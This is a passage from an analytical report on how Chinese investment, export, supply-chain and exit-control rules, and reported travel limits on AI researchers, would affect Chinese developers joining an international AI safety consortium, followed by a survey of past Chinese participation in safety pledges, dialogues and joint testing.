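Article 15 lets the NDRC, MOFCOM and other departments review any overseas investment that affects or may affect national security, as well as later sales of the assets. XBMA (2026) calls the order China's clearest legal basis yet for reviewing and unwinding overseas deals. If the order had been in force a year earlier, officials would have had a more natural legal basis for the Manus decision, provided they treated the founders' holding in Singapore as an investment from China.

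Officials haven't yet published detailed procedures for the review, so companies don't know how it works. Lan and colleagues warn that if a deal falls outside the ordinary approval and filing system, the parties have no formal way to ask for clearance. They suggest that companies approach officials informally and keep a record of their own risk assessment. A cautious company may therefore rely on an unwritten answer even where a regulation exists.

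It is also unclear how far back the review reaches. Lan and colleagues think officials can apply it to existing investments. Morrison Foerster says they might reopen closed deals, as American officials have done. Pillsbury thinks the treatment of existing offshore holdings depends on further rules.

#### Filing, fines and reports

The review operates alongside the older approval and filing system, which CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* (2026) says the order leaves unchanged. The NDRC's detailed measures, which took effect on 1 December 2026, require prior approval for projects in sensitive places, such as conflict zones, or sensitive sectors, such as weapons development. Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) says other direct investments only need a filing. Companies not owned by the central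 government file with the province if the project is worth less than $300 million.

Fines under Order No. 837 are between 0.1 and 1 percent of the investment. A company that put $1 million into a foreign body without a required filing would first face a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, and up to $10,000 if it refused to correct the omission. These amounts would matter little to a company the size of Alibaba. A ban on new overseas investment for one to three years would be far more serious for a company with businesses in many countries. The managers responsible can also face personal fines.

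The December measures also require investors to report major adverse developments, including foreign demands to hand over technology or sell their stakes, according to China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026). The NDRC's explanation refers to demands by countries and regions, so the requirement probably doesn't cover a consortium's request for test results. But the August draft covered foreign demands for technology or data that threaten national interests, according to MLex's *China plans outbound-investment reporting on foreign data, technology demands* (2026), and a company with an investment in the consortium might report a request to be safe.

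### Following foreign rules against Chinese partners

Membership could create a different problem if the consortium told its members not to deal with certain Chinese companies, for example because they were under American sanctions. In April 2026 the State Council issued supply chain regulations that could penalise a foreign member for obeying. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that officials may investigate a foreign organisation that interrupts normal transactions with Chinese partners or discriminates against them. If this causes or may cause substantial harm to China's supply chains, officials can impose countermeasures without proving intent to harm China.

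Withholding a jailbreak warning from Huawei would probably not meet that test, since the omission seems unlikely to damage a supply chain, but cutting off Huawei's software or cloud services under the same consortium rule might. Morgan Lewis points out that the regulations don't define "normal transactions" or "discriminatory measures", so a foreign member with a large business in China couldn't be sure which actions would meet the test.

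Complying with a foreign rule may not be a defence in a Chinese court either. CMS describes a case that China's Supreme People's Court published in June 2026, in which a Singaporean shipping company refused to deliver goods because of foreign sanctions. A Shanghai court applied a different statute, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and ordered the company to pay compensation, although Singaporean law governed the contract.

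The April regulations penalise foreign organisations for interrupting transactions, but they also require everyone in China to carry out the government's countermeasures. If officials banned cooperation with the consortium, its Chinese member would have to stop cooperating, and staff who refused to comply could face personal restrictions.

On 5 August 2026 MOFCOM put seven American entities, including a non-governmental organisation, on its countermeasures list. Organisations and individuals in China may no longer cooperate with them. Article 25 of Order No. 837 also allows officials to extend measures against a foreign company to bodies that it helped to establish or helps to run. If China sanctioned one founding member of a consortium, it could therefore ban Chinese companies from working with the whole group. The ministries say that these powers are defensive and don't affect normal market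 activity.

### Signing a non-binding charter

Zhipu would clearly need no filing under the investment rules to sign a charter that sets out safety principles, costs nothing and gives it no vote. Signing would not be an outbound investment, because Zhipu would contribute no assets and acquire no rights in a foreign body. The foreign investment review wouldn't apply either, because no foreigner would gain influence over Zhipu. A countermeasures ban would still prevent Zhipu from signing, since such a ban covers cooperation of any kind, paid or unpaid.

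### Joining a foreign non-profit with a vote

Paid membership is harder to classify. In a body like the Frontier Model Forum, where members pay fees and have seats on the operating board, an official could say, in terms close to the wording of Article 2, that a Chinese company had contributed assets and received a management right in return.

The NDRC's older guidance, *境外投资核准备案常见问题解答* (2021), suggests a narrower reading. It listed the main kinds of outbound investment under the 2017 rules: acquiring land, natural resource rights, infrastructure, companies or other assets; building fixed assets; setting up companies or adding money to them; joining equity funds; and controlling companies through agreements or trusts. The list, which was not exhaustive, did not include membership of an association. The guidance defined control as more than half the votes, or the power to direct a company's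 operations, finances, staff or technology, so one vote among seven does not give a member control.

The 2017 rules lapsed on 1 December 2026, so the NDRC's guidance is no longer binding. It is still useful because the 2017 definition was almost identical to the one in Order No. 837. The guidance shows that the 2017 rules already covered financing, guarantees and management rights, although Reed Smith (2026) says the order significantly expanded the definition by adding them. The order instead expanded who counts as an investor.

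An ordinary membership fee therefore looks more like payment for a service than an investment. A member would have a weaker case for this if it had helped found the consortium, given it starting capital and could claim a share of its assets if it closed. Even then, if officials treated the contribution as a non-sensitive investment, the company would normally only have to file with its province. The NDRC and MOFCOM could still open a security review, and they would probably be more interested in what the company planned to share than in its fee.

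### Joining through a Singapore subsidiary

A Chinese developer could also have a subsidiary in Singapore join the consortium, sign the agreement and pay the fees. Setting up the subsidiary is an outbound investment and needs the usual filing, though many developers that sell abroad will already have such a subsidiary. Order No. 837 also covers reinvestment by overseas companies, so if a membership fee did count as an investment, the order would still apply when the subsidiary paid it.

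The subsidiary's local staff could attend meetings without having to travel out of China. They could freely share their own research done in Singapore, as long as it didn't build on restricted technology from the parent, and they could pass on anything the parent had published.

It would help much less with technology the parent develops in China, because sending unpublished methods, weights or test data to Singapore already counts as an export. Article 13 also rules out the obvious alternatives, such as flying engineers out to explain a restricted method or training the Singapore team by video call.

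Lawyers are less certain about what happens after a lawful transfer. Morgan Lewis (2026) warns that Chinese authorities may claim authority over technology that originated in China even after a foreign company has bought it, including over its further development and any onward transfer. If so, a company with permission to send a method to the subsidiary might still need separate permission to share it with Anthropic or Google. A careful company would name the consortium in its original licence application, but it would then gain little from using a subsidiary.

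## Limits on travel by AI researchers and executives

A Chinese company's Singapore-based staff can attend a consortium's meetings without having to leave China, but the people other members would most want to meet mostly live in China. Since 2025, journalists have reported that Chinese officials limit some of these people's trips abroad. Since September 2026, Order No. 841 has also set out when officials may stop a citizen from leaving the country over a technology export violation. Press accounts often don't distinguish the reported limits from the published law, although most of the reported limits still allow people to travel.

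### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it means for the traveller | Evidence that it applies to AI staff at private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Officials discourage a trip, but the person may go | Anonymous sources |
| Duty to report trips | The person tells officials about a trip but needs no permission | Anonymous sources |
| Travel approval | The person needs official permission before each trip | Anonymous sources; published law only for people with access to state secrets |
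| Employer holds the passport | The person has to get the passport back before travelling | Anonymous sources |
| Exit ban | Border officers stop the person from leaving | Published law, plus press reports of individual cases |

China has long limited travel by people in the state sector, but extending these limits to private companies is unusual. Bloomberg's May 2026 report, republished in full by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), notes that state-owned companies hold their senior executives' passports and that prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists have faced travel restrictions for years.

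Only an exit ban has a clear effect at the border. According to *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), by two lawyers at Han Kun, a public official's failure to get the employer's approval for travel or to hand back a passport is generally an internal matter for the employer. Border officers can enforce a restriction only after a legally authorized body has formally imposed it and notified the immigration administration.

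An Alibaba engineer who ignored an unwritten instruction to ask permission to travel could still fly abroad if she had her passport and no authority had banned her from leaving China. She would be taking a serious risk, because officials could ban her before her next trip.

Travel approval has a published basis for one group, because the State Secrets Law requires people in posts with access to state secrets to get it before going abroad. This could cover engineers whose company works for the military or a ministry. It probably would not cover the founder of a start-up that sells a chatbot to the public, unless officials had classified some of the start-up's work.

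### Advice and passports in 2025

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* dates the advice to March 2025 and says officials reportedly feared data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. The advice wouldn't affect travel to a meeting in London or Singapore. Although it was not a ban, a founder who needs the same government's approval to launch products may not feel free to ignore it.

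In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. Employees would know whether the company had taken their passports, but might not know whether officials had ordered it. The company could have had its own reasons, such as making it harder for foreign competitors to recruit its engineers.

The evidence that other private companies hold employees' passports is weaker. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes top engineers and researchers being asked to surrender their passports to their employers, and cites Bloomberg, apparently its May 2026 report. However, the full text of that report mentions passports only in connection with state-owned companies and Communist Party officials, and describes the new limit at private companies as a requirement for official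 approval.

### Travel approval at private companies

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring some people in advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. These people include founders, researchers and executives. Officials choose them by how important they judge each person to be to the country, rather than only by seniority or employer, so a junior researcher with rare knowledge could need approval when a more senior manager does not.

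Bloomberg's sources were "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the subject is sensitive. Some of them may have received the instruction themselves or worked with people who had. They could then reliably report what officials told particular individuals, but not how many people are on the list or how officials apply it across the industry. Bloomberg said it was unclear how broad the limits were and what levels of seniority they covered. It did not name the agency that approves travel, say how many people were affected or describe a refused trip.

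The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's faxed request for comment, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba. Their silence is weak evidence of whether the story is true, since Chinese ministries often ignore such requests even when a story is wrong.

The report also distinguished the new requirement from an older one, under which some engineers at private companies had already been reporting their foreign travel plans to the authorities without necessarily needing permission. Unlike reporting a trip, waiting for approval may cause an engineer to miss a meeting even if officials eventually agree.

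Many readers connected the requirement with the Manus case, but Bloomberg's sources said the two weren't necessarily linked. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), Nusca says the new elements are the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement for permission to travel abroad to some families. The most detailed retelling comes from the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The wider limits cover well-known start-up founders and heads of strategically important companies in AI-related fields. If officials consider an AI or chip executive's work critical to national security, the executive's spouse and children also need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. Officials plan to add more people over time. Two sources said agencies had already told several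 specialists to get their relatives' trips approved.

According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026), Bloomberg noted that not all of the listed people and their families are barred from leaving, and that it was unclear whether the family rule applied to everyone on the list.

Newspapers in several countries carried the story, but most repeated Bloomberg's report, so the number of articles adds little evidence. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (2026) cited its own source, an executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company. He said he and other staff with access to secrets had faced travel restrictions for several years, and even a trip to Hong Kong required strict approval. But his wife and children could still travel, and his children could apply to study abroad.

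His account supports the claim that some staff need approval to travel, and it suggests that the family rule is selective. It is less useful as evidence about AI developers, because he makes chips and his description of the affected staff suggests that the long-standing rules on state secrets apply to them. Neither Sing Tao's article nor the one by the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) includes an official response to Bloomberg's report.

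According to Asia Times (2026), authorities have been piloting limits on travel by employees' relatives in parts of the rare-earth industry since June 2025. Family members of core staff must apply well before going abroad, and employees in key posts must tell the Party organisation if their children plan to study abroad. This precedent makes Bloomberg's account more plausible, because officials would be extending an existing practice to AI.

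Restricting travel by researchers' families discourages defection, since researchers are less likely to stay abroad if their families are in China. It could also give researchers a reason to decline a consortium's invitation, if accepting would draw official attention to their families' holidays.

### What Article 4 requires

Order No. 841 is a much firmer source than the press reports, because the State Council published its text on 31 July 2026. It has 19 articles, most of them about other matters such as travel agents and foreigners' visas. Article 4 sets out three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving:

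| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The person served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| The person broke the law abroad and endangered national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after verification | Six months to three years after returning to China |
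| The person violated rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another relevant State Council department | Not stated |

The technology ground has two conditions. First, the person must have violated "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations", as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Sending restricted technology abroad without a licence would clearly qualify. The words "or other" leave the list open, so officials might also include the rules on sending data abroad. Failing to register a technology on the October draft list might count too, since the registration duty is part of technology export administration.

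Second, the violation must be one that "may endanger" industrial or technological security, so officials don't have to show that harm occurred. A columnist quoted by Asia Times takes the phrase to mean that the authorities will act as a precaution.

MOFCOM can bar someone from leaving China for a technology violation even if no court or regulator has punished that person. It decides for itself whether the person broke the rules and whether the breach may endanger security. Provincial commerce departments cannot impose such a ban, however, so MOFCOM in Beijing would have to consider the case of an engineer in Hangzhou. A ban for document fraud does require an earlier penalty, because it starts when the penalty ends.

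The ban has no minimum or maximum length, and Song and Guan also note that it has no uniform term. MOFCOM could stop the engineer from travelling even where an unpaid exchange might lead to no fine. In principle, the ban could last longer than the three-year limit on the other two grounds.

### Notice and appeal

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The order does not create its own appeal procedure, but under general Chinese administrative law, a person can usually ask for an official review of a decision or sue.

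The authority may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. This exception could apply to many technology cases, because a ban on this ground already depends on a danger to industrial or technological security. A person who receives no notice may find out about the ban only at the airport, and would have trouble challenging a decision whose reasons are secret.

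Song and Guan read Article 6 as requiring notice before a ban takes effect. The text is less clear, because it requires the authority to notify the immigration administration and inform the person but does not specify which must happen first.

### How widely officials could use it

The government says the order does not restrict ordinary travel. On 11 September 2026, the Ministry of Justice said it was a misreading to claim that leaving China would become harder for ordinary people. Four days later, when the order took effect, the National Immigration Administration made a similar statement in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). An unnamed professor at the China People's Police University told the newspaper that Article 4 applies only if a person has broken the rules and the conduct may endanger security, so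 it does not target business trips or academic exchanges.

Song and Guan reach the same view from the text, writing that officials may not restrict a person's travel solely because of occupation or employer, and that the order creates no general system of exit approval. On this reading, MOFCOM could not use Article 4 to ban DeepSeek's researchers from travelling merely because they work there, or to ban a researcher's husband because of her job.

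Critics worry about how officials will apply the order. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, says in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases will show outsiders how China uses the order. Human Rights Watch argues in *New Border Decree Curtails Right to Leave* (2026) that the order gives officials more discretion to bar people arbitrarily and violates the right to leave one's country.

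Han Kun's lawyers seem right about Article 4, but their argument does little to protect AI researchers, because officials can stop them from leaving without using that article. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already bars a citizen from leaving if a State Council department decides that the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule. Officials could bar a researcher mostly because of her occupation, by deciding that she knows too much to travel safely.

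Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Asia Times that there are too many such dangers to list in legislation, and that the new order names one of them. If he is right, Article 4 gives an example of when the general power applies without limiting it. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC (2026) goes further and reads the order itself as a clear legal basis for exit bans beyond specific export violations. That reading is hard to reconcile with the wording of the technology ground, but it describes the older law well.

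The order still matters because it shows companies which conduct officials have in mind. In an explanation that Xinhua published with the order, the ministries said one problem they wanted to address was people leaving in breach of the rules and then illegally transferring technology abroad. In Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), Trivium China called the rules another sign of how serious China is about stopping transfers of key technology and technical knowledge.

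### Manus's founders

The best-known exit restrictions on people in AI came before Order No. 841. The Financial Times reported that authorities had barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving China during an investigation into the company's sale to Meta. CISTEC dates the reports to March 2026 and says Manus's chief executive was among those barred.

The order did not yet exist, so officials probably relied on Article 12 of the older law. The restriction also came before the April decision that blocked the sale. If the reports are correct, officials were willing to keep founders in the country before publicly establishing that anyone had broken a rule. This suggests Article 4's requirement of a violation would not have protected them.

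The case is weaker evidence about travel to safety meetings. The founders were central witnesses in the inquiry into the sale, and a government may want such people to stay until it finishes. A researcher who wants to attend a two-day workshop is in a different position. But the case is relevant to Chinese citizens who work abroad, because officials stopped the founders from leaving China even though they worked in Singapore.

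### Evidence from conferences

If travel approval works as reported, some senior people from Chinese AI companies should be missing from conferences abroad. Attendance figures by employer and country would show this, but they are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. Counts of accepted papers are a poor substitute, because a paper needs only one author to present it, and that author may already live abroad.

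Total conference attendance would probably be weak evidence of travel limits, because officials reportedly restrict specific individuals. Keeping fifty founders and leading scientists at home would barely change the number of Chinese visitors at a conference with thousands of participants. Better evidence would be a pattern of invited speakers cancelling after accepting, or appearing by video while less senior colleagues came in person.

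Chinese AI researchers and executives may miss events abroad for reasons other than Chinese travel limits. The host country may refuse a visa or decide too late, or a company may keep its engineers at home before a product launch. Organisers often learn only that a speaker "could not travel", and someone whom officials had told to stay at home might prefer not to give the reason.

Attendance at the 2026 workshops of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, may help separate these causes. NeurIPS (2026) has accepted 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, all between 11 and 13 December. If researchers from Chinese companies go to Sydney and Paris but avoid Atlanta, a likely cause would be American visa policy or the 2025 advice against visiting the United States. If senior company researchers are missing from all three cities while their junior colleagues attend,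 travel approval would be a better explanation. The comparison would be rough, because people also choose a city by distance and which workshops interest them.

For now, the claim that the limits have already reduced scientific contact rests mostly on predictions. Bloomberg wrote that the limits might force ambitious engineers to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, telling the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent.

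### A meeting in London

Suppose a consortium invites Alibaba to a two-day workshop in London, and the company wants to send its head of safety research and a junior tester.

The junior tester probably isn't on the list of people who need approval. She needs a passport, a British visa and a truthful reason for the trip. Under Article 3 of Order No. 841, immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check the reason, and may refuse exit to someone who gives false information. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and under Article 11 an organisation that writes a false one faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $7,000), though collecting it from a foreign consortium would be difficult. The consortium should therefore describe the workshop accurately, and not call a closed session on model vulnerabilities an academic conference.

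The head of safety research may need travel approval. Officials have published no criteria, deadline or appeal procedure for it, so he can't know how early to apply or what would help his case. A consortium could invite people months ahead and let companies send substitutes. This would work well for technical sessions but less well for a meeting where leaders are supposed to make commitments, since founders and executives are the people most likely to need permission.

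Both employees also have to be careful about what they disclose. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), also from Han Kun, advises companies to check before a trip whether the planned activities involve controlled technology or sensitive data, and to make such checks part of their export-control procedures. If the head of safety research explained a restricted training method in answer to a question, his permission to travel would not count as an export licence. MOFCOM could ban him from leaving again after he returned.

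### A meeting in Shanghai

If the consortium met in Shanghai, staff who live in mainland China could attend without their passports or permission to leave. Hong Kong would be a worse choice because mainland residents need a travel permit to go there, even though it is part of China, and Sing Tao's source said his trips there required strict approval.

The difficulty would shift to the foreign members. Article 5 of the order requires immigration and visa authorities to enforce entry bans on foreigners on China's countermeasures or similar lists. American companies might also hesitate to send staff who know valuable secrets. CISTEC notes that Chinese law allows officials to stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case or if another law or regulation provides for it. Chong mentioned Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in June 2026.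 The American government says China is holding him improperly, while China says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law.

A Chinese citizen who works for an AI developer's Singapore office could enter China without difficulty, but might need permission to leave if officials had put her on the list of people whose travel is restricted.

### A video call

Video calls avoid limits on travel, so a founder without a passport or someone under an exit ban could take part unless officials had imposed other restrictions. A consortium that held most of its meetings online would lose little in routine discussion.

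Technology export rules still apply, however, so an engineer who explains a restricted method on a call, without a licence to export it, may commit the violation that Article 4 requires for an exit ban. If MOFCOM thought the disclosure might endanger technological security, it could stop her from going abroad on a later holiday.

The company can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which subjects she may discuss and keeping a record of the review. Both are ordinary precautions that Song and Guan recommend for staff who travel.

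### A one-year staff loan

Lending a researcher to a foreign member for a year is the hardest of the four activities. If the researcher is on the list, officials would have to let someone they consider strategically important spend that year among American competitors, which they would probably see as close to emigration. If each trip needs separate approval, he would also need permission to return to his foreign post after visiting his parents for the Spring Festival. His wife and children might need approval to join him, and if officials refused, he might reasonably decide not to go.

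A less prominent researcher would have a better chance, since she may need no approval, but her knowledge would still be subject to the export rules. Chen, Duan and Xie connect Article 4 with the outbound investment order's limits on sending technical staff abroad, and say that exit controls now help enforce the technology rules. Song and Guan advise reviewing long foreign postings and joint research in advance, and setting careful written limits on what staff may share. A loaned researcher would be of limited use if she had to check each answer with a lawyer in Hangzhou, because a loan works best when colleagues can talk freely every day.

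The host country might prevent the loan even if Chinese officials agreed to it. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers. A posting at a member's London office would avoid that obstacle but not the Chinese restrictions.

The consortium could instead lend a foreign researcher to the developer's office in Hangzhou, so that no Chinese employee would need to travel. China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists. The developer would still need to control what technical knowledge the visitor took home, and the foreign member would have to accept the risk that its researcher might disclose its secrets to the developer.

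## Which international safety efforts Chinese developers have joined

The rules give officials wide discretion, so past cooperation with foreigners is some of the best evidence of what officials allow in practice. Chinese developers have signed a safety pledge in Seoul, held seats in American non-profits, written test standards with American companies and published safety results in a British journal. Universities and state institutes have done much more. But no Chinese developer is publicly known to have privately given foreign developers or testers its model weights, an unpublished method or data about an incident.

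### Pledges by companies

Zhipu is the clearest case of a Chinese developer joining a foreign-led safety effort. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. MiniMax and a smaller Beijing developer, 01.AI, signed later.

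It isn't clear whether Zhipu asked officials before signing. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have publicly endorsed or objected to the signature. Zhipu went further than the government, which did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit.

Chinese law restricts little of what the companies committed to do. They agreed to publish what they safely could and share more sensitive details with trusted parties, such as "their respective home governments". Zhipu could therefore keep its commitment by sharing those details with the Chinese government, without telling foreigners anything unpublished. Zhipu missed the Paris deadline for its framework, but so did some Western signatories, so the delay is poor evidence that Chinese officials obstructed the company.

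Official backing is much easier to document for the pledge that Chinese companies made at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their models before release, protect data and be more open about how their models work. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to stop at a risk threshold.

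Two months later, Wei Liang, a vice president of the state institute CAICT, cited the companies' domestic commitments to a foreign audience in Paris as an example of Chinese industry's work on safety, according to the state-run news site Guangming Online.

### Seats in foreign organisations

In October 2018, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had founded the group to discuss AI's social effects. Baidu left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost.

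Alibaba sat on the founding board of MLCommons, an American benchmarking body launched in December 2020, alongside Google, Facebook, Intel and Nvidia. MLCommons first measured how fast computers train and run models, and only later built AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful answers. In 2018 Tencent became a top-level member of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and, like the Frontier Model Forum, is a 501(c)(6) association.

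These memberships are good evidence that Chinese officials had no general objection to companies paying fees to an American association or voting in one. They are weaker evidence of how officials would view membership in a safety consortium, because the Linux Foundation's projects publish their code and neither of the other two bodies required members to reveal secrets about their best models. All three companies also joined years before Order No. 837 and the October draft.

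Chinese and American companies have also written safety tests together. In April 2024, at a United Nations event in Geneva, the World Digital Technology Academy published two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, led the work on the standard for language models. Specialists from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu and Tencent, among others, contributed to the two standards. The language-model standard sorts attacks into four classes, from random inputs to attacks by someone with full access to the model's internals.

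This is probably the closest that companies from the two countries have come to exchanging testing methods, and the result was public from the start. Contributors may have shared unpublished details while drafting, but there is no public record of it.

### Dialogues between scientists

Alibaba and Tencent attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and China's government signed the summit's declaration. Since then, professors have usually represented China in the more technical discussions.

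The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of that summit. It reviews published evidence on what advanced AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work. Governments nominated its advisory panel, and the Chinese member for the first full edition, in January 2025, was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His nomination documents the Chinese state's backing for a project that did not need confidential company data.

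The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including several winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants sign joint statements in their own names. The summary of the Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), calls on states to support safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research on ways to verify safety claims independently.

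Chinese officials have supported these meetings. In Beijing, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the organisers wrote that the officials were enthusiastic about the statement, which proposed "red lines" such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Developers can discuss such limits without describing how their own models work.

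Some private talks included American companies but not their Chinese competitors. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the talks. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Beijing may have preferred to send academics, or the organisers may have thought academics could speak more freely.

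In the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries agreed on priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Consensus argues that even rivals can gain from sharing some safety research, as competing aircraft makers do from sharing information about accidents. But it only lists research problems and did not require any company to share its solutions.

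Some researchers have ties to both a university and a company. Tang Jie, who spoke at the Paris event where Wei Liang cited the domestic commitments, was listed on the programme as a Tsinghua professor, but he is also a founder of Zhipu. A safety consortium might find it easier to invite such people as academics, although the export rules would still apply to what they know from their companies.

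### Joint papers and tests

Chinese and foreign scientists often publish on AI safety together. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Its authors included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Tsinghua scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. Researchers at Peking University worked with colleagues at Cambridge and several other universities on a long survey of alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Neither paper required access to an unreleased model.

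DeepSeek has taken part more directly, by answering foreign reviewers' questions about safety during ordinary peer review. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model after review by eight outside experts. In response to reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety, including tests against competing models. However, it had released R1's weights eight months earlier, so the reviewers were examining a model that anyone could already download.

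Foreign institutes can test Chinese models without the developers' cooperation. In 2025 CAISI, the American testing office, evaluated several DeepSeek models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It reported that they were much easier to hijack or jailbreak than the American models it compared them with. DeepSeek did not take part in the work and is not known to have had a chance to correct mistakes before publication.

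Chinese groups also test foreign models on their own. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes a study in which a Chinese data company and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models. American and Chinese testers could learn more by comparing their findings on the same models, but there is no public example of a joint test by CAISI and a Chinese institute.

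### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023. A year later, ten members, including Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched an international network of such institutes in San Francisco. The network has run joint tests of AI models, and in December 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

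China wanted to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but is not a member. The network launched before Chinese agencies had decided who would host an institute. Its founding members are mostly American allies, so China might not have been invited even if it had decided sooner.

China created the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent it in dealings with foreign safety institutes. The association appeared in public at a side event of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. Guangming Online listed eight members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two institutes under MIIT (one of them CAICT), the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. These members formed the association with government support.

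None of the eight is a company. A foreign institute that wanted to test an unreleased DeepSeek model could ask the association for an introduction, but the association has no known power to provide the model. It is still a plausible intermediary for a consortium, because its members include people whom Chinese officials trust and foreign scientists already know from IDAIS.

The Paris event, an official Chinese event about cooperation on AI, also produced a rare direct contact. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the main American developers, was among the organisations that sent the more than 60 invited experts, according to Guangming Online. Chinese state media were willing to publicise the contact, but the report mentions no agreement or further meetings.

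### Channels that Beijing has built

Beijing has given more political support to an organisation of states than to contacts between companies. Xi Jinping proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, according to Fudan University (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organisation's aims as international cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

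The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. The United States did not sign. Because the organisation's members are governments, Zhipu could not join it as a company, as it could the Frontier Model Forum, though companies might take part in projects. None of the leading Western developers is based in a founding member country, so the organisation can't yet connect them with Chinese developers.

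The signing took place the day before the 2026 World AI Conference opened in the same city. The annual conference lets Chinese developers meet foreign researchers without leaving the country. Chen and Gu, writing for the state-run Global Times, report that Xi spoke at the opening and called for "international consensus" to guide the technology. They also present Moonshot's open release of Kimi K3 as part of China's contribution to AI governance. Officials who think this way regard publishing weights as international cooperation in itself.

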